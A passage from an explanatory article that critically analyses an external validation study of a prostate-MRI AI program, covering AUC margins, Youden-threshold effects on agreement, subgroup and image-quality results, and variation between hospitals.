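| Pass mark | 62.5% | 69.6% | 68.0% |

Hall compares the software's 83% in PRIME with 67.4% for "unassisted radiologist evaluation", and its 87.7% in London with 72.8%. The two radiologist figures are almost identical to the protocol's estimates, so they almost certainly come from the PI-CAI readers' results, adjusted for the cancer rate, rather than from radiologists reading these scans. By the same measure, the software's lead in Stockholm is about 13 points.

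The AUC for London is the least certain. If 4% of the men had significant cancer, the cohort contained only about 16 known cases, and an AUC based on so few could easily be 0.12 too high or too low. The margins are about 0.04 for PRIME and 0.03 for Stockholm.

The protocol adjusts the AUCs for cancers that may have gone undetected in men who had no biopsy. Each man with a clear scan and no biopsy starts with a 3% chance of significant cancer, which a statistical model raises or lowers according to his age and PSA level. A computer then randomly labels him as having cancer or not, using that chance. It repeats this 100 times for the whole cohort and averages the resulting AUCs. In Stockholm, 765 men had no biopsy, so a 3% chance would mean about 23 undetected cancers, in addition to roughly 190 known ones.

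The right starting chance is debatable, since the EAU cites a rate of 6% for men with a score of 1 or 2. The simulated cancers are also unrelated to what the scans show. Detecting a real cancer that the experts missed therefore doesn't raise the software's AUC, and the adjustment probably makes that AUC slightly too low.

### An easy test to pass

Despite the software's lead of 13 to 16 points over the average radiologist, Saha and colleagues concluded only that its performance was "comparable" to standard-of-care readings. The details of the test support that conclusion better than a claim of clear superiority.

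Much of the software's lead comes from the choice of threshold. The average radiologist's 67.5% in PRIME is based on a threshold of 3, which radiologists use because they would rather raise a false alarm than miss a cancer. The software's threshold was chosen to maximise Youden's index (sensitivity plus specificity minus 1), which usually produces far fewer false alarms. Since most of the men had no cancer, fewer false alarms mean more agreement.

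A simulation in the protocol shows how much this matters. The researchers simulated 1,000 men, 30% of them with cancer, and several programs of differing accuracy, then applied two thresholds to each program.

| AUC of simulated program | Agreement at the radiologists' specificity | Agreement at the Youden threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 63.2% | 70.0% |
| 0.85 | 67.0% | 77.2% |
| 0.90 | 68.5% | 82.5% |
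| 0.99 | 69.9% | 95.1% |

A program with an AUC of 0.85, close to the real software's 0.86 in PRIME, matches the diagnosis about as often as the average radiologist does when both produce the same share of false alarms. Most of its advantage appears only when the threshold changes. Even the program with an AUC of 0.75, much less accurate than the PI-CAI radiologists, would pass the test in a cohort the size of PRIME's.

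The researchers preferred Youden's index because a threshold matched to the radiologists would have capped even a near-perfect program at about 70%. That reason is sensible, but the choice means that the program's threshold and the radiologists' judgments serve different aims. The researchers also advise hospitals not to use the threshold they chose for patients.

Agreement is a poor measure in any group where few men have cancer. A program that cleared every man would agree with the diagnosis for about 70% of the men in PRIME, 83% in Stockholm and 96% in London. It would pass in all three, and in London it would beat the real software. A threshold chosen by Youden's index would never clear every man, because that gives an index of zero (0% sensitivity and 100% specificity). But the example shows why the AUCs are better evidence than a pass on agreement.

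The estimated agreement for the average radiologist is also probably too low, because the PI-CAI readers lacked the help that hospital radiologists have. The sensitivity (96.1%) and specificity (69.0%) of PI-CAI's hospital radiologists would give an expected agreement in PRIME of 0.30 × 96.1% + 0.70 × 69.0%, or about 77%. The software would still pass, but its lead would shrink from nearly 16 percentage points to about six.

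The screening estimate also depends on the doubtful assumption that healthy men's scans are as hard to read in a screening programme as in a clinic. Under that assumption, the average radiologist would give a score of 4 or 5 to about 28% of men without significant cancer. In the two Swedish screening programmes that Wallström and colleagues studied, local radiologists gave no more than 18% of 50-year-olds a score of 4. The age groups differ, but the gap is large enough to suggest that screening radiologists would match the diagnoses more often than estimated.

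About half of the negative diagnoses in PRIME, six in ten of those in London and eight in ten of those in Stockholm were based on experts' agreement about the same images that the software read. The software's high agreement with the Stockholm diagnoses therefore mainly shows that it clears the same men as experts do. That would be useful to a screening programme short of radiologists, but it is weaker evidence that those men are healthy.

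Saha and colleagues acknowledge much of this, and they warn in the protocol that the test does not show whether the software is as good as the radiologists who originally read these scans. PARADIGM, the trial MedImaging International describes, should provide some of the missing evidence, because its urologists will biopsy suspicious lesions that only the software finds.

### Age, ethnicity and image quality

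According to Yesil, the men's age, ethnicity and baseline risk, and the cancer's location in the prostate, shifted the software's mean AUC by only 0.02. This is the most direct evidence so far on ethnicity. It is encouraging, but it cannot rule out a moderate loss of accuracy in one group.

Only PRIME and the London trial recorded ethnicity, so the analysis by ethnicity had at most 866 men, with around 160 known cancers. The researchers planned to divide them into four groups (White; Asian; Black, African or Caribbean; and mixed or multiple). If one group had 15 men with known cancer and 70 others, its AUC would have a margin of error of about ±0.12. An average shift can also hide a larger drop in a single group. Hall reports that the researchers named small numbers as a limitation of their subgroup analyses.

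Image quality made more difference. Yesil reports an AUC of 0.88 on scans of optimal quality and 0.78 on poor ones.

Some of that gap may come from the patients, if the hospitals with poor images also had more difficult cases. Radiologists probably do worse on poor images too, so a hospital with such images can't assume that its radiologists would be better than the software. It does have good reason to improve its images before buying the software.

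Centres preparing for PRIME may also have had better baseline scan quality than in routine practice, according to Urology Times' *Study shows prostate MRI quality varies greatly across global sites*, which covers a check of their scans. If so, the AUC of 0.86 in PRIME is somewhat optimistic for an ordinary hospital.

### Opposite results in Stockholm and London

The researchers also applied a stricter threshold to men whose diagnosis had been confirmed from tissue. This threshold had a sensitivity of 73% to 76% and a specificity of 88% to 90%. Hall reports that in Stockholm the software found over 26% more high-grade cancers than the radiologists but more than doubled the number of needless biopsies. In London, it found about as many cancers as the radiologists and reduced needless biopsies by over 19%.

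The percentages compare the software with a different set of radiologists in each city, so they may differ because the radiologists did, even if the software performed the same in both. The table assumes that the software had the same sensitivity (74.5%) and specificity (89%) in both cities, the middle of each range, and that these rates held for all the men. It shows the radiologists' results per 1,000 men, calculated from the reported differences and the protocol's cancer rates.

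| | Cancers found | Needless biopsies |
|---|---|---|
| Stockholm, radiologists | 101 of 170 | 46 |
| Stockholm, software | 127 of 170 | 91 |
| London, radiologists | 30 of 40 | 130 |
| London, software | 30 of 40 | 106 |

On these assumptions, the Stockholm radiologists flagged about 6% of the men without significant cancer, and the London radiologists flagged nearly 14%. The same software would therefore seem to flag too many men when compared with the Stockholm radiologists, but relatively few when compared with the London ones. Thresholds differ between whole screening programmes, as they do between individual readers.

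In the table, the doubling of needless biopsies amounts to 45 more for 26 more cancers found, or fewer than two per extra cancer. Many doctors would accept that, given that the PSA density rule described earlier avoids about eight needless biopsies for each cancer it misses. These numbers are rough, though, and "more than double" could mean considerably more than 91 needless biopsies.

An extra cancer counts only if the man had a biopsy even though the radiologists' reading had not flagged him. This could have happened with men who scored 3, who had biopsies in these trials although the usual threshold for screening is 4. If that explains the 26%, the Stockholm radiologists had seen many of the extra cancers and scored them as doubtful. Lowering their threshold to 3 would have caught those cancers without any software, but would also have caused more false alarms.

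The London result depends on very few cancers. The cohort had about 16, of which the software and the radiologists each found perhaps 12, so two or three different answers could have put either clearly ahead. The Stockholm result is firmer, and it fits what Langkilde and colleagues found in Gothenburg, where a different network raised more false alarms than the radiologists did.

Whatever the cause, a hospital cannot copy the threshold from SCARLET-1 and expect the published results.

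### Very good in 32% of hospitals, worse in 28%

News reports in November 2026 drew attention to a different finding, the variation between hospitals. *AI spoort prostaatkanker op met wisselend resultaat* (van den Elsen, 2026), published on the Dutch health-care site Skipr, reported that the software did excellently in 32% of hospitals, averagely in 40% and less accurately in 28%. ZorgKrant.nl's *Prostaatkanker nauwkeurig opgespoord door AI* gives the same figures and credits a press release from Radboud University Medical Center, which coordinated the study. Neither article defines "excellent".

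In Yesil's figures, the software's AUC was 0.90 or higher at eight of the 25 sites (32%), below 0.80 at seven (28%) and in between at the other 10. The split was based on these AUCs, so the labels don't show whether the software did better or worse than the radiologists at each site. The radiologists may also have struggled at the seven sites where its AUC was lowest.

Chance could account for much of this spread. PRIME had an average of 26 men per city, about eight of them with significant cancer. If the software's true AUC were 0.86 at each of 25 hospitals of that size, the AUC measured at each would have a standard error of about 0.09. About a quarter of the hospitals would then fall below 0.80 and a third would reach 0.90 by chance, which is very close to the reported split. Real sites differ in size (Stockholm alone supplied more than 1,000 men), and the software's accuracy surely varies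 somewhat between hospitals. But the split alone is weak evidence of how much it varies, and a hospital near the bottom of the list might do well if tested again with more men.

The outside test covered 20 cities, so either some cities had several sites or the 25 hospitals include some that supplied training scans. If some did supply training scans, the software would have had an advantage there, and its results at entirely new hospitals could be worse.

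Yesil treats image quality as the decisive cause of the differences between sites. Henkjan Huisman, who led the research, says in ZorgKrant.nl that the role software can play depends on a hospital's expertise and mix of patients as well as its images. The difference of 0.10 in AUC between good and poor scans supports Yesil's explanation better than the list of sites does, because it is based on men from many hospitals and is less affected by chance at any one of them.

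Huisman also says the study does not prove that using the software improves patients' outcomes. ZorgKrant.nl adds that the technology is not yet available in clinical practice. That must refer to systems like PI-CAI-2B, because hospitals can already buy several commercial programs, none of which SCARLET-1 tested.
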